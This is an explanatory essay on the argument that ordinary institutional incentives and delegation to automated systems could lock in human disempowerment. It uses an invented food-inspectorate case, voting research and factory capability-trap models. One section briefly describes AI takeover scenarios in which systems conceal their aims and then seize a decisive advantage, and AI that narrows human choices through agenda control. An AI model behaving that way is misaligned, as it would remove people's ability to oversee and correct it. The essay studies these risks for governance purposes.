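# Lock-in of human disempowerment through ordinary institutional incentives

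## What the argument claims

Societies rely on institutions such as food inspectorates, bank supervisors and disease laboratories to notice dangers early and stop them. One line of argument in AI governance holds that a society could permanently lose this ability without anybody choosing to. Budgets, careers and market pressure would push these institutions to focus on harms that everyone can already see and to pass the remaining work to automated systems, until people could no longer control the institutions that act on their behalf.

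Suppose a country has 200 food-safety inspectors, who visit every dairy, cannery and packing house once a year. One spring, an outbreak of *Listeria*, a bacterium that thrives in soft cheese and cold meat, kills eleven people. The director rightly moves 60 inspectors to tracing the source. They find it, the newspapers praise them, and the finance ministry makes the outbreak unit permanent. Nobody has decided to cut routine inspection, but only 140 inspectors are left to do it, so they visit each site every seventeen months. After two more outbreaks, 80 are left, and they visit every two and a half years.

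At that point a firm offers software that reads temperature logs, cleaning records and laboratory results from every plant and scores each plant for risk overnight. In a trial it finds more violations than the reduced inspection staff does. The director buys it, and would have had trouble justifying a refusal. At first inspectors review every score, but they nearly always agree with the software, so after a few years they review only one in fifty. The older inspectors retire, and their replacements make too few visits to learn how to sense that something is wrong when they walk through a plant.

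Fifteen years in, a contaminant turns up that no log records. The inspectorate still has its building, its statute and a director who signs the annual report, but nobody on the staff can tell whether the software's scores are wrong, or could run the inspections if they were. A new director works out that rebuilding that expertise would take eight years and a fifth of the budget, and that the outbreak unit would have to shrink in the meantime. The benefit would be outbreaks that never happen, under some later director, so she renews the software contract.

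The inspectorate lost *preventive capacity*, which is the people, skills, data, money and authority an institution needs to foresee and prevent harm. Money is the easiest of these to restore. A parliament can double the budget quickly, but the inspectorate may still have nobody who knows how to inspect a cannery. Tracing the outbreak was *crisis response*, meaning work on harms that have already become visible. Passing the risk scores to software was *delegation*.

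*Human disempowerment* is a state in which people can no longer effectively influence the large systems that shape their lives, even if they keep formal rights such as the vote. What happened in this one office falls far short of that, since the country's voters can still elect a government that promises more inspectors. They would be disempowered if electing it no longer changed what anyone checked, and if they had also lost influence over their banks, courts and hospitals. The word can also describe individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studies "situational" disempowerment, in which reliance on an AI assistant leaves someone with a distorted picture of reality or with value judgments that are not really their own. The paper treats the society-wide kind as more structural and more permanent.

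*Lock-in*, finally, is a condition that persists because no one able to end it would gain enough to make the effort worthwhile. The new director could start rebuilding tomorrow, but she has no good reason to. Writers on the long-term future often mean something stronger. The essay *Here Are The Pathways*, for instance, reserves the word for features of the world that stay stable for centuries or longer. Lock-in in the incentive-based sense need not last that long, since it may end if the rewards change. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) also uses a strict standard, calling disempowerment permanent only if humanity has lost both its influence over civilization's course and any realistic means of restoring it. The paper points out that delegation alone does not meet this standard, since people may keep the right to decide and the option of replacing the system.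 Getting from "nobody gains by rebuilding" to "nobody can ever rebuild" therefore takes a large further step in the argument.

### The five premises

Set out in order, the argument runs:

1. Institutions, and the people who run them, gain less by preventing harm than by responding to it.
2. Crisis work and delegation therefore erode preventive capacity.
3. Below some threshold, rebuilding costs more than any institution stands to gain from it.
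4. No outside pressure, whether from competition, elections or law, reverses the loss.
5. This happens in enough institutions at once to disempower people durably.

"Gain" covers budgets, promotions, votes and revenue. The threshold is the level of capacity below which decline causes further decline and ordinary effort can no longer restore what was lost. The inspectorate probably crossed it around the time the last people able to train a successor retired, though nobody would have noticed then.

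Any of the five premises can fail on its own. If prevention is rewarded, the decline may never start. If no threshold exists, a slightly larger budget gradually restores the inspectorate. If voters punish the government hard enough after the next outbreak, the country rebuilds the inspectorate at great expense, but the loss isn't locked in. And a society could lose its food inspectorate and still govern itself well in every other respect. The conclusion needs all five premises, so someone who gives each an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it hold, should give all five together about a one in three chance.

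### Where the argument comes from

Neither of the two main sources lays out the premises this way. The wider thesis and the name "gradual disempowerment" come from *Gradual Disempowerment* by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025). They ask why economies, states and cultures serve ordinary people fairly well. One reason they give is that people deliberately steer these systems by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The other is that the systems depend on people. Firms need workers, and customers with wages to spend, while states need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence matters more than the deliberate steering, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen it absent.

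The state is Kulveit and colleagues' clearest case. A government that needs educated workers has a reason to build schools, and one that needs a motivated army has a reason to extend political rights. Human police can also refuse an order. If AI systems generate the taxable income, staff the offices and patrol the streets, these incentives and checks weaken, even if the constitution stays the same. They cite "rentier states" as a precedent, which live on oil revenue or similar income and so depend less on their citizens. In an interview for CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, Kulveit said that such states tend to be authoritarian for this reason. The comparison is suggestive but limited, because oil states still need human soldiers and officials, and no state has yet existed that needs neither.

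The argument is that people would let this happen because each step benefits whoever takes it. A company that insists on human oversight of every decision falls behind one that doesn't, and governments fear falling behind their rivals in the same way. Kulveit and colleagues stress that the process requires no scheme or power grab, only people and institutions following their local incentives. They consider the objection that people would notice and coordinate to stop it, and answer "not necessarily", because losses of human influence in the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another.

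The argument's proponents credit earlier writers with the worry, including Nick Bostrom and Paul Christiano. Bostrom's 2002 taxonomy of existential risks includes a slow erosion of human potential or core values through evolutionary development. In his 2019 essay "What failure looks like", Christiano feared that machine learning would make people better at getting whatever they can measure, and that this would lead to a "slow-rolling catastrophe". A small example of the measurement problem is software that checks every temperature log in the country but misses a contaminant that no log records.

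Prevention plays little part in this account, but it is central to Sahoo (2026), *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*. The paper is set around 2049, when governments already depend on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work. Policy myopia is the habit of putting visible crises ahead of invisible structural risks. Sahoo rejects the usual diagnosis that this is misallocated attention, which better-designed budgets could correct. Sahoo argues that an institution under pressure to react fast comes to see human deliberation as slow and costly, so it cuts some of it. The institution then gets worse at deliberating, which makes the next cut look even more sensible.

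Sahoo names three mechanisms. In "salience capture", information systems that compete for attention make short-term, emotionally charged events look more urgent than slow problems, and institutions spend accordingly. In the "capacity cascade", each crisis uses up emergency funds, investigators and analysts, until the institution can no longer plan for the long term even if it tries. In "value lock-in", automated systems keep pursuing the values their designers encoded at one moment, while people's values change.

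Sahoo's central claim is that as institutions lose capacity, disempowerment "locks in through normal institutional incentives". An institution could in theory rebuild its expertise, but it would have to take money from crisis response and from AI systems that already do the job efficiently. Sahoo argues that rational institutions will choose not to, and presents a small mathematical model and US budget figures alongside the claim.

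This reasoning does not fully support Sahoo's use of the words "irreversible" and "primary". If the reasoning is sound, it shows that no institution has a reason to pay for recovery under current incentives. That is lock-in in the incentive-based sense, but it falls short of Sienicki and Sienicki's standard for permanence. Sahoo also calls policy myopia the primary mechanism of gradual disempowerment, but the firms that Kulveit and colleagues describe replace workers because machines are cheaper and faster, and they would do so even in a decade without a crisis. Crises are therefore one route to disempowerment. Both causes were present in the inspectorate, where outbreaks reduced the routine staff and a cheap substitute made the shortage tolerable.

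### Coups, takeovers, handovers and thin budgets

Nobody in the inspectorate's story plots to take power, so there are no plotters to catch. This distinguishes it from an AI-enabled coup, which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described in an April 2025 report on how a small group could use AI to seize power. It also differs from the usual picture of an AI takeover, in which systems with aims of their own conceal them for a while and then act abruptly to gain a decisive advantage. The inspectorate's risk-scoring software worked as its buyers intended throughout. Kulveit and colleagues hold that humans can be disempowered even when AI works as intended, so making each system follow its designers' intentions will not be enough to prevent it.

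A deliberate handover is a separate matter, and AI executives argued about one in public in November 2026. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that people should not be okay with a "handover" of society to AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, denied wanting one. In a post that NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* quotes at length, he called turning over governance to AI "a terrible idea" and complained that people confuse it with the more ordinary idea of AI doing specific tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug.

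That distinction seems right as far as intentions go, but the worry about gradual disempowerment is that many ordinary tasks could add up to a handover nobody intended. In the Homeland Security News Wire interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at the think tank RAND, says that every single decision to delegate might make perfect sense, yet thousands or millions of them could still leave no human really deciding anything. He and the mathematician Alvin Moon have modelled several ways this could happen. The subtlest is "agenda control", where the AI has no vote but shapes the options that people see. For example, the inspectorate's officials might still choose which plants to visit, but from a list that the software had drawn up.

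Plain underfunding is the hardest thing to tell apart from lock-in, because the two look the same for years. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which is responsible for nearly 80% of the country's food supply, resembles the invented inspectorate in many ways. It missed its legal targets for domestic food inspections in every fiscal year from 2018 to 2023, according to *FDA Food Safety Inspections*, a January 2025 audit by the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress. Officials told the auditors that emergencies such as outbreaks directly affect the agency's ability to carry out routine inspections. They also blamed a 35-day government shutdown and the COVID-19 pandemic. In July 2024 the agency had 432 investigators. Nearly a quarter of them could already retire, and a replacement takes about two years to train.

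The gap is wider for foreign inspections. The law sets a target of 19,200 a year, and GAO counted an average of 917. CBS News' *Farm linked to cyclosporiasis outbreak hadn't been inspected in 7 years* (2026) reports just under 1,000 in 2025. The farm, in Mexico, is the suspected source of an outbreak of intestinal illness. Meeting the legal target would cost about $743 million a year, more than a tenth of the FDA's whole budget. But the agency's own analysis found that it needs 4,695 inspections, which would cost roughly $182 million at the same $38,700 per visit.

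This shortfall is underfunding that Congress could reverse, because the cost of fixing it is known and the FDA still employs people who can train their successors. Whether it is also lock-in depends on whether anyone with the power to fund the fix will ever gain by doing so. The FDA has missed its foreign inspection targets for ten years under both parties, which is not encouraging. Foreign inspections did recover from a pandemic low of 64 in fiscal 2021, but they fell by 29% in 2025.

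Hardly any of this involved AI. *FDA Continues Shift of Inspections to States and Development of AI Tools* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that the FDA is shifting routine domestic inspections to the states after a mass departure of staff, and is working on AI models to predict foodborne illness and flag seafood shipments that break US law. The missed targets predate those projects. The first three premises can all hold in an agency that uses no AI, because prevention can bring little reward, crises can take resources away from it, and rebuilding can burden whoever orders it more than it benefits them. Even Sahoo's budget case, which covers 2008 to 2024, concerns crisis spending rather than AI. AI matters more for what happens next, because it offers a substitute good enough that few people miss what was lost and, if Kulveit and colleagues are right, leaves governments and firms with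 less need of the people who would complain.

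## Why preventing harm is rewarded less than responding to it

When the director in the food-inspection example moved 60 inspectors to tracing an outbreak, the newspapers praised them. If their routine visits had prevented the outbreak, nobody would have known to praise them. The attribution problem is that when no harm occurs, outsiders can't easily tell whether to credit good prevention or good luck.

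Outsiders can learn little about prevention from a few years without a disaster, as an invented example shows. Suppose a river has a 2% chance of flooding a city each year, and maintaining the levees halves that. A mayor who neglects the levees has a 92% chance of getting through a four-year term without a flood, against 96% for a mayor who maintains them. A voter who can't inspect the levees, and who starts out thinking neglect and maintenance equally likely, should put the chance of maintenance at 51% after four years without a flood. A flood should raise the voter's estimate of neglect much more, to about two in three, but even a neglectful mayor has less than an 8% chance of facing one before the next election. *Hoping for the best, unprepared for the worst* (Fox and Van Weelden, 2015) analyses a career-minded policymaker in this position, whose employer sees neither his ability nor his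 actions and has to judge his ability from the outcome.

The economists Anandi Mani and Sharun Mukand generalised the point in a 2007 paper on democracy and "visibility". They argue that politicians favour public goods whose results help voters judge who is competent. A famine is hard to miss and immediately reflects badly on a government. Chronic malnutrition has many causes and changes slowly, so a government that reduces it gets little credit. But prevention can also be visible, as airport checkpoints are to every passenger. The premise that institutions gain less by preventing harm is therefore most plausible for prevention that the public doesn't see, such as routine inspection.

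### What wins votes after a disaster

The best-known evidence comes from US elections. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) matched federal disaster spending to presidential election results in about 3,100 counties for the five elections from 1988 to 2004. They estimated whether the president's party did better in counties that had received more relief or preparedness spending in the three years before the election. Relief included payments to farmers for lost crops and grants for clearing debris, while preparedness included flood control, hurricane planning and firefighter training. The estimates control for storm damage, the party's previous vote in the county, fixed differences between counties and nationwide effects in each election year.

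An increase in relief spending from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of 0.77 percentage points for the president's party, or about $27,000 per extra vote. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes, and the central estimate was slightly below zero. Even at the favourable end of the margin of error, a similar proportional increase in preparedness spending gained the party less than a sixth as much as relief did. However, relief isn't handed out at random. Counties that had voted more heavily for the president's party got more of it, and if aid also went to places where support for the party was already rising, the estimate for relief would be too high.

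Healy and Malhotra estimated that preparedness spending, which voters were ignoring, was a very good investment. Spending 1% more on preparedness over two presidential terms, about $6.7 million, was associated with 0.105% less disaster damage in the next term. Damage averaged $47 billion a term, so the saving was about $49 million, or just over $7 for each dollar spent. When they also counted later terms, allowing for interest and for levees wearing out, their estimate rose to about $15 for each dollar.

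The $15 figure is uncertain. The standard error on the underlying estimate implies a range of roughly $1.60 to $13 for the one-term figure, though even the low end is more than a dollar. The figure is also an average over the projects that the government chose, and the next project on the list would probably return less. In medicine, most preventive measures improve expected health but don't save money, according to *An Ounce of Prevention*, an economic analysis of health policy. Low spending on prevention is therefore not always proof of a distorted incentive.

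Healy and Malhotra tested several explanations for why voters ignored preparedness and found little support for most of them. If voters credited projects to the wrong president, they should at least have rewarded projects that started and finished within a single term, but they didn't. If voters had short memories, spending in the last year before the election should have counted for more, but it didn't. Voters also rewarded larger projects no more than small ones. Healy and Malhotra had no data on news coverage, so they could not test whether voters had never heard of the projects.

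The study found that voters rewarded relief only when it went directly to individuals. Relief for whole communities, such as clearing debris, won no more votes than preparedness did. Almost all preparedness money (99.6%) also went to communities, so the study can't cleanly separate voters' dislike of paying early from their liking for cheques. An outbreak-tracing unit doesn't send anyone a cheque, so if crisis work brings an inspectorate more money, the reason is more likely to be press coverage and the finance ministry than grateful voters. Similarly, in firms, a person who rescues a late project gets more credit than one who keeps a project on schedule.

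Voters' gratitude for disaster relief can last beyond the next election. A 2011 study by Michael Bechtel and Jens Hainmueller found that the German government's response to the 2002 Elbe flood raised the governing Social Democrats' vote share in the affected areas by about 7 percentage points that year. About a quarter of that gain remained in 2005, and none in 2009. That is a decent electoral reward, and it starts immediately, whereas a levee may not prevent a flood until someone else is in office. But the study did not measure prevention spending, so it does not show whether voters would reward prevention as much.

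### How sensible voters could end up punishing prevention

Healy and Malhotra call voters myopic. In *Preventing Prevention*, Gailmard and Patty (2019) built a formal model in which fully rational voters still get too little prevention. The key assumption is that politicians know their own motives and voters don't. In the outcome it describes, voters are certain that incumbents spend less on disaster prevention than would be good for voters, yet they re-elect those incumbents at very high rates and would punish one who spent more.

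A simplified example shows how this seeming paradox can arise. Suppose that of 100 governors, 80 care only about protecting the public and 20 also profit from construction contracts. Voters see how much each governor spends on levees, but not why. Suppose also that 20 of the honest governors and 15 of the self-interested ones order a big levee programme.

A voter who sees a big programme should conclude that there is a 43% chance (15 in 35) that the governor is self-interested. The chance is only 20% for an unknown challenger, so the voter picks the challenger. Honest governors who want to keep their jobs therefore cut their programmes, which makes any remaining big programme look even more suspicious. Self-interested governors then cut theirs too, if they value office more than the contracts. Nearly all governors underspend and win re-election. Voters know that the levees are too low, but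 they gain nothing by voting a governor out for it, because her successor would face the same suspicion.

So a competent, honest official may spend too little on prevention because spending enough would make her look corrupt. In the example, anything that reveals why she spends the money or removes the chance to profit would help, such as an independent estimate of the flood risk or a rule that keeps governors out of the contracting. Publicising how much she spends wouldn't help, since voters already see that.

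An experiment supports part of this. In *Who Do You Trust?* (Andrews, Delton and Kline, 2023), people played a game in which "citizens" could pay to prevent a disaster, while "leaders" knew the true cost and could exaggerate it. Citizens trusted leaders less and gave less to prevention when leaders stood to gain from exaggerating (UConn Today, *When it Comes to Disaster Prevention Policies, Who Can We Trust?*). A laboratory game is very different from a governor's race, but this one shows that people can notice a bad incentive and contribute less because of it.

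Other models explain underinvestment differently. In Denter (2024), voters interpret news about climate change in the way that suits them, and there is always an equilibrium in which they ignore the bad news and politicians follow. *Preventing Controversial Catastrophes* assumes that groups disagree about how likely an economic disaster is. This disagreement cuts demand for preventive policy by as much as 40%, mostly because people can buy private insurance instead. Costly policies may then pass only after a disaster.

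Election results alone can't settle which of these accounts is right. *Learning about Voter Rationality* (2023) similarly argues that we should expect a disaster itself to change votes even if voters are rational and don't blame anyone for the weather, because it gives them a chance to learn about the incumbent. The answer matters in practice because independent oversight would help suspicious voters much more than voters who don't want to hear bad news.

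### Voters, officials or information?

There is also good evidence that voters like prevention. For *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024), Gilens, Mendelberg and Short surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69% wanted the government to prioritise prevention over relief, and 20% wanted the reverse. Majorities of Trump voters and of people with little trust in government also put prevention first. The preference barely weakened after respondents read arguments for relief. Before the survey mentioned either idea, 30% of respondents brought up prevention in their own words, and 33% brought up relief.

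In an experiment about votes, each respondent rated hypothetical governors running for re-election. Some governors had raised spending on prevention or relief, and their descriptions said they had increased taxes and cut other programmes to pay for it. Raising prevention spending improved a governor's support 3.3 times as much as raising relief spending did. The share of respondents who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and 1.5 for relief.

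Gilens and colleagues also reinterpret earlier work by Bechtel and Mannino (2021), which set out to explain mass opposition to disaster preparedness, though its results seem to show little such opposition. The median respondent, asked to divide $100 million between preparedness and relief, gave 48% to preparedness, a far larger share than the US government does. More than 60% of respondents would spend between $2 million and $14 million on a dam that would prevent $20 million in damage if a flood came.

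Supporting prevention in a survey commits respondents to nothing, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. They found 11 disaster-prevention measures that state legislatures had put on general-election ballots between 1990 and 2022. Voters approved nine of them (82%), compared with 75% of all measures that legislatures put on general-election ballots over a similar period. At the 75% rate, about eight of the 11 would have passed, so the result shows only that prevention is about as popular as other proposals. Some of the votes also came soon after a disaster, when support was probably at its highest.

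These findings and the county results can both be true if people value prevention but rarely find out who provided it. Healy and Malhotra recorded how people voted with the information they already had, while Gilens and colleagues told respondents whether the governor had raised spending on prevention. Real voters seldom hear this so plainly, and they hear it alongside an opponent's attacks.

Officials may also misjudge their voters. 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a brief on research by Sarah Anderson, Rob DeLeo and Kristin Taylor, reports that legislators typically think the public cares more about help after a disaster than about preparedness. Nicholas Short, one of Gilens's co-authors, says in Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) that officials should feel emboldened to spend more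 on prevention.

It would be odd, though, for officials whose jobs depend on reading voters to be wrong for decades about whether voters value prevention. They may have misjudged what voters want while correctly seeing that prevention has not won votes. As Gilens and colleagues suggest, officials who think nobody cares about prevention may not bother to publicise it. Voters then don't hear about it and can't reward it, and the next official draws the same conclusion from the results. That cycle could last a long time, but it is more fragile than a real preference for relief would be, since one governor who campaigned successfully on her levees might break it.

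Voters' suspicion, as described in Gailmard and Patty's model, may still be an obstacle to prevention. Respondents in the 2021 survey did not find the risk of corruption an especially good reason to prefer relief, which is evidence against this. But they were told that the governor's money went to prevention, which is what a suspicious voter would doubt.

A few programmes suggest that prevention can be made visible. In the late 1990s the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) ran Project Impact, which gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to prepare for disasters with local businesses. Healy and Malhotra found that the change in the Democrats' vote share from 1996 to 2000 was 1.9 points better in participating counties than elsewhere. FEMA chose the communities, so other differences between these counties and the rest might explain the gap. The Bush administration cancelled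 the programme in February 2001, on the day an earthquake struck the Puget Sound area, where observers credited Project Impact with limiting the damage.

This evidence supports only a weaker form of the first premise. Unseen prevention wins few votes, at least in US presidential elections, but this seems to be more because voters don't see it than because they don't want it. The data is also limited, since the county results stop in 2004 and the newer surveys use hypothetical governors. None of it measures promotions or agency budgets, which probably matter more to the director of an inspectorate than votes do.

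### Whether engagement ranking makes it worse

If prevention is rewarded less because it is less visible, AI systems that influence what people see could make the problem worse. Sahoo calls this "salience capture". As AI systems that compete for attention promote emotional, short-term events, Sahoo expects institutions to prioritize those events, even when they know that preventing an economic collapse would do far more good than managing a visible employment crisis. Sahoo provides no data to support this claim.

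The claim is that ranking by engagement favours emotional material, that this draws public concern away from slow risks, and that budgets follow public concern. There is decent evidence for the first part. In a 2025 audit of Twitter's ranking algorithm, Smitha Milli and colleagues found that it amplified emotionally charged and hostile political posts, compared with a chronological feed. The audit did not examine disasters, prevention or public spending, so the other two parts remain conjecture.

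Newspapers and television were enough to produce a bias towards visible crises long before ranked feeds existed. FEMA officials told Healy and Malhotra that the agency's focus on relief grew partly because criticism after the Loma Prieta earthquake of 1989 and Hurricane Andrew in 1992 concentrated on failures to help victims.

Attention to a crisis can also help prevention. In January 2005 experts were calling the flood risk in California's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb", but little happened. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August, 64% of California's voters approved a $4.1 billion bond for flood control. Support was 67% in Los Angeles County, even though most of the spending would not directly protect it. Gilens and colleagues cite an experiment in which local officials became more willing to back an expensive infrastructure repair after learning that a newspaper had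 covered the flooding caused by the infrastructure's failure. Attention to a disaster seems to help people prevent a repeat of it. Risks with no recent disaster to draw attention to them lose out, and these include most of the slow structural risks that worry Sahoo.

Public support for prevention after a disaster often doesn't last. After Hurricane Betsy hit New Orleans in 1965, the federal government began a levee project due for completion in 1978. The date slipped to 1991 and then to 2008, so the levees were still unfinished when Katrina hit. Interest in that project faded without ranked feeds. Sahoo's claim would be much stronger with evidence that voters' willingness to pay for prevention after a disaster has faded sooner since ranked feeds became common.

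## How crisis work uses up the capacity to prevent crises

The second premise is that work on today's crisis reduces an institution's ability to prevent the next one. This is a stronger claim than that institutions earn little credit for prevention, because an institution could do too little prevention every year for that reason without getting any worse. The most developed account of how crisis work could have this effect comes from research on factories. Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, describe a "capability trap", in which pressure for immediate output crowds out maintenance and learning. Performance then falls, which increases the pressure further.

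Nelson Repenning and John Sterman, of MIT's business school, wanted to know why companies so rarely stick with improvement methods that work. One such method was Total Quality Management, a set of techniques for finding and removing the causes of defects. Companies that were serious about adopting it outperformed their competitors, yet fewer than 10% of the Fortune 1000, the largest US companies, had a well-developed programme. Repenning and Sterman carried out more than a dozen case studies, in industries from semiconductors to oil. *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement* (Repenning and Sterman, 2002) closely examines one division of a US carmaker, using 64 interviews with 56 people.

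### The four loops

An organisation's output depends on how many hours its people work and how much they achieve in each hour. Repenning and Sterman call the second factor capability, which includes the condition of the equipment, the skills of the staff and the quality of the procedures. Training and maintenance build capability, while wear, staff turnover and changing requirements erode it.

A manager who is missing a target can get people to *work harder*, through overtime, shorter breaks and closer supervision. A 20% longer week may produce 20% more, but only for as long as the overtime lasts. The alternative is to *work smarter*, which means finding out why things go wrong and removing the cause. That raises the output of every later hour, but some attempts fail, and improvement takes a few months for something as simple as a machine's yield and can take several years for something as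 complex as product development.

Working harder does little damage until people run out of hours. After that, they can find more time only by skipping training, maintenance and record-keeping. Output rises again because capability has not yet fallen. Repenning and Sterman call this the *shortcuts* loop.

In the *reinvestment* loop, neglected machines then break down more often, so output falls short again and staff spend even more of their time on repairs. The loop can also run the other way, with fewer breakdowns leaving more time for maintenance. But Landry and Sterman argue in *The Capability Trap* that the downward direction is more likely. Extra hours of urgent work have to come out of improvement time, whereas managers can choose whether to put the hours saved by improvement back into it, and they may cut staff or raise the target instead.

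The director of the invented food inspectorate took a shortcut when she moved 60 inspectors from routine visits to tracing an outbreak. In the reinvestment loop that follows, fewer visits to canneries and dairies would let more hazards through, and the resulting outbreaks would take more inspectors away from visits. This loop depends on routine visits preventing outbreaks. If they did not, crisis work would still use up staff time, but it would not create more crisis work.

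### Why managers draw the wrong lesson

Repenning and Sterman argue that daily contact with a factory often misleads its managers about what neglect is doing to it, even though they can inspect it more easily than voters can inspect a levee. A supervisor who postpones maintenance gets a "grace period" in which costs are lower and output is higher because no machine stops for servicing. The breakdowns come months later, when so much else has changed that few people connect them to the postponed maintenance.

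Managers tend to blame the workers instead. People look for causes that are close to an event in time and place, and a worker stands next to the defective part, while the bad training that caused it may have happened a year ago. Repenning and Sterman also cite the "fundamental attribution error", the tendency to explain what people do by their character and overlook their situation.

Pressuring the workers then seems to prove the manager right. Repenning and Sterman describe a manager who needs six more productive hours a week from each person and assumes that they are slacking. Under pressure, the staff find two hours by cutting breaks and other idle time, and the other four by skipping training and improvement work without the manager seeing. The manager sees a gain of six hours and so overestimates the slacking by a factor of three. When output falls some months later, it seems obvious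 to the manager that the staff have started slacking again.

Staff make this harder to detect, because few want to tell a boss that they can't meet all their targets. At the carmaker, supervisors built up hidden stocks of parts so that their machines would always look busy. Engineers called their weekly progress meeting the "liar's club" because everyone claimed to be on schedule. When managers discover such tricks, they have real evidence that staff can't be trusted, so they add monitoring, which takes up more time. One boss made a project manager phone in a status report every hour until a late prototype worked.

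In a firm caught in the trap, last-minute rescues also earn people promotion, and over time the rescuers fill the senior posts and favour others like themselves. One project leader told Repenning and Sterman that he had risen this way. *Past the Tipping Point* (Repenning, Gonçalves and Black, 2001) quotes a senior manager who complained that an engineer at his company who forced through a late change became a hero, and everyone else concluded that routine testing months ahead didn't count. In an inspectorate, the head of the outbreak unit would be a natural choice for the next director. She might do the job well, but her career would have taught her that the important work starts after people fall ill.

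This is some evidence on promotions, which the election studies lacked, but it comes from interviews with managers. Repenning and his co-authors did not count who was promoted and for what.

The same executive led two improvement programmes at the carmaker, one in manufacturing and one in product development. Between 1988 and 1995 the manufacturing programme cut the average time to make a product from about fifteen days to less than one, and freed enough floor space for the division to drop two of five planned factories. The product development programme mostly failed, and none of the engineers interviewed thought it had materially changed their job.

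Repenning and Sterman attribute the difference to delay. Manufacturing took less than a month, so the executive had to persist for only a few months before the results convinced people. Product development projects took more than three years, and in the meantime the engineers had less time for their normal work and no results yet. They conclude that the trap is most likely where improvement pays off slowly, where many other things change in the meantime, and where staff have no time to spare. Preventing rare disasters fits the first two conditions well, and in an overstretched agency it fits all three.

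However, one pair of programmes can't establish this. The two differed in more than timing, since the development programme also gave engineers new software that their computers couldn't run. Repenning and Sterman acknowledge that they studied a single organisation and relied on people's memories of programmes that had already ended.

### A worked example

An invented example, simpler than the researchers' own models, makes the timing clearer. Suppose an inspection office divides its time between inspecting and keeping itself competent, which covers training, repairing equipment and updating its records on each plant. Let *s* be the percentage of time it spends on keeping competent, and let *K* be its capability, which starts at 100. The number of inspections it completes each quarter is:

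Output = (100 − *s*) × *K*/100

Each quarter the office loses 10% of its capability, *K*, as people leave and records go out of date, and gains 0.5*s* points. When *K* is 100 and *s* is 20, it loses 10 points and gains 10, so *K* stays at 100 and output stays at 80.

If the director cuts *s* to 10, output rises to 90 at once, because *K* is still 100. Over the next three quarters it falls to 85.5, 81.5 and then 77.8, which is lower than before the cut. In the long run *K* settles at 50 and output at 45. But over the first eighteen months, the office completes slightly more inspections in total than it would have without the cut (481 against 480). A director who leaves at that point has a respectable record, and output keeps falling under her successor.

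The successor can reverse the decline. If she restores *s* to 20 after *K* has fallen to 50, output first drops from 45 to 40, because her staff spend less time inspecting and aren't yet any better at it. Output passes 45 again after two quarters, and the office makes up the lost inspections within a year. Output eventually recovers fully, although it takes more than five years to reach 76. The arithmetic therefore doesn't lock the office in, and a successor would leave *s* at 10 only if she misread the problem or couldn't survive two bad quarters.

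The outcome is very different if the office has to complete 80 inspections every quarter, whatever condition it is in. Staff must then inspect for as long as that takes and can spend only the remaining time on keeping competent, so *s* = 100 − 8000/*K*. At a capability of 100 this leaves 20% of their time, which is just enough. Suppose a few experienced inspectors resign and *K* drops to 95:

| Quarter | Capability (*K*) | Time left for keeping competent (*s*) | Inspections |
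|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0 | 15.8% | 80 |
| 2 | 93.4 | 14.3% | 80 |
| 3 | 91.2 | 12.3% | 80 |
| 4 | 88.3 | 9.4% | 80 |
| 5 | 84.1 | 4.9% | 80 |
| 6 | 78.1 | 0% | 78.1 |

For five quarters the office meets its target, so anyone who looks only at the number of inspections sees nothing wrong. In the sixth it misses the target even though its staff spend all their time on inspections. If they keep trying to meet it, they never have time for training again, and capability falls by 10% every quarter from then on.

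The threshold exists because the demand is fixed. The office gains and loses capability at the same rates as before, when it recovered from a much deeper fall by letting output dip for a while. If the requirement were 70 inspections, the threshold would be a capability of about 84, and the office would recover from the drop to 95 without help. Even in the fourth quarter of the table, it could get back above 100 by completing 70 inspections a quarter for the next five quarters. But someone would need the authority to allow that, and would have to answer for 50 missing inspections.

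Small gains also compound when demand is fixed. A capability of 105 grows to 106.4 and then to 108.2 if the office keeps the time it saves. Landry and Sterman's point about asymmetry matters here, because a finance ministry that sees the office meet its target with hours to spare may well cut posts.

The demands on a real agency are seldom completely rigid. The US Food and Drug Administration missed its domestic inspection targets for six years in a row and kept operating, but it still had to respond to outbreaks. An agency that can postpone prevention but not crisis work can keep going for a long time while its preventive capacity shrinks.

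### When a temporary overload does permanent damage

*Past the Tipping Point* applies similar reasoning to product development, drawing on more than five years of research in US manufacturing firms. One of its cases shows how a rescue can look like good management. A maker of recreational products started "Project X" late and rushed the early planning, and the prototypes had serious flaws. Developers worked almost non-stop for months, a vice-president joined the reviews, and the product launched on time. "We are a good fourth-quarter team," one manager said. But the company had taken engineers off other projects without changing the projects' schedules, so those projects would also reach the design stage with their planning unfinished.

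In the simplest version of Repenning and colleagues' model, a firm launches one product a year while planning the next year's, and the product closest to launch gets staff first. Skipped planning leads to more design faults a year later, and fixing them takes more staff away from planning. A firm that does 60% of its planning this year manages about 75% next year and almost all of it the year after, while a firm that does 40% manages only about 25% next year and ends up doing none. Two otherwise identical firms could therefore perform very differently permanently, depending only on how much planning they did at the start.

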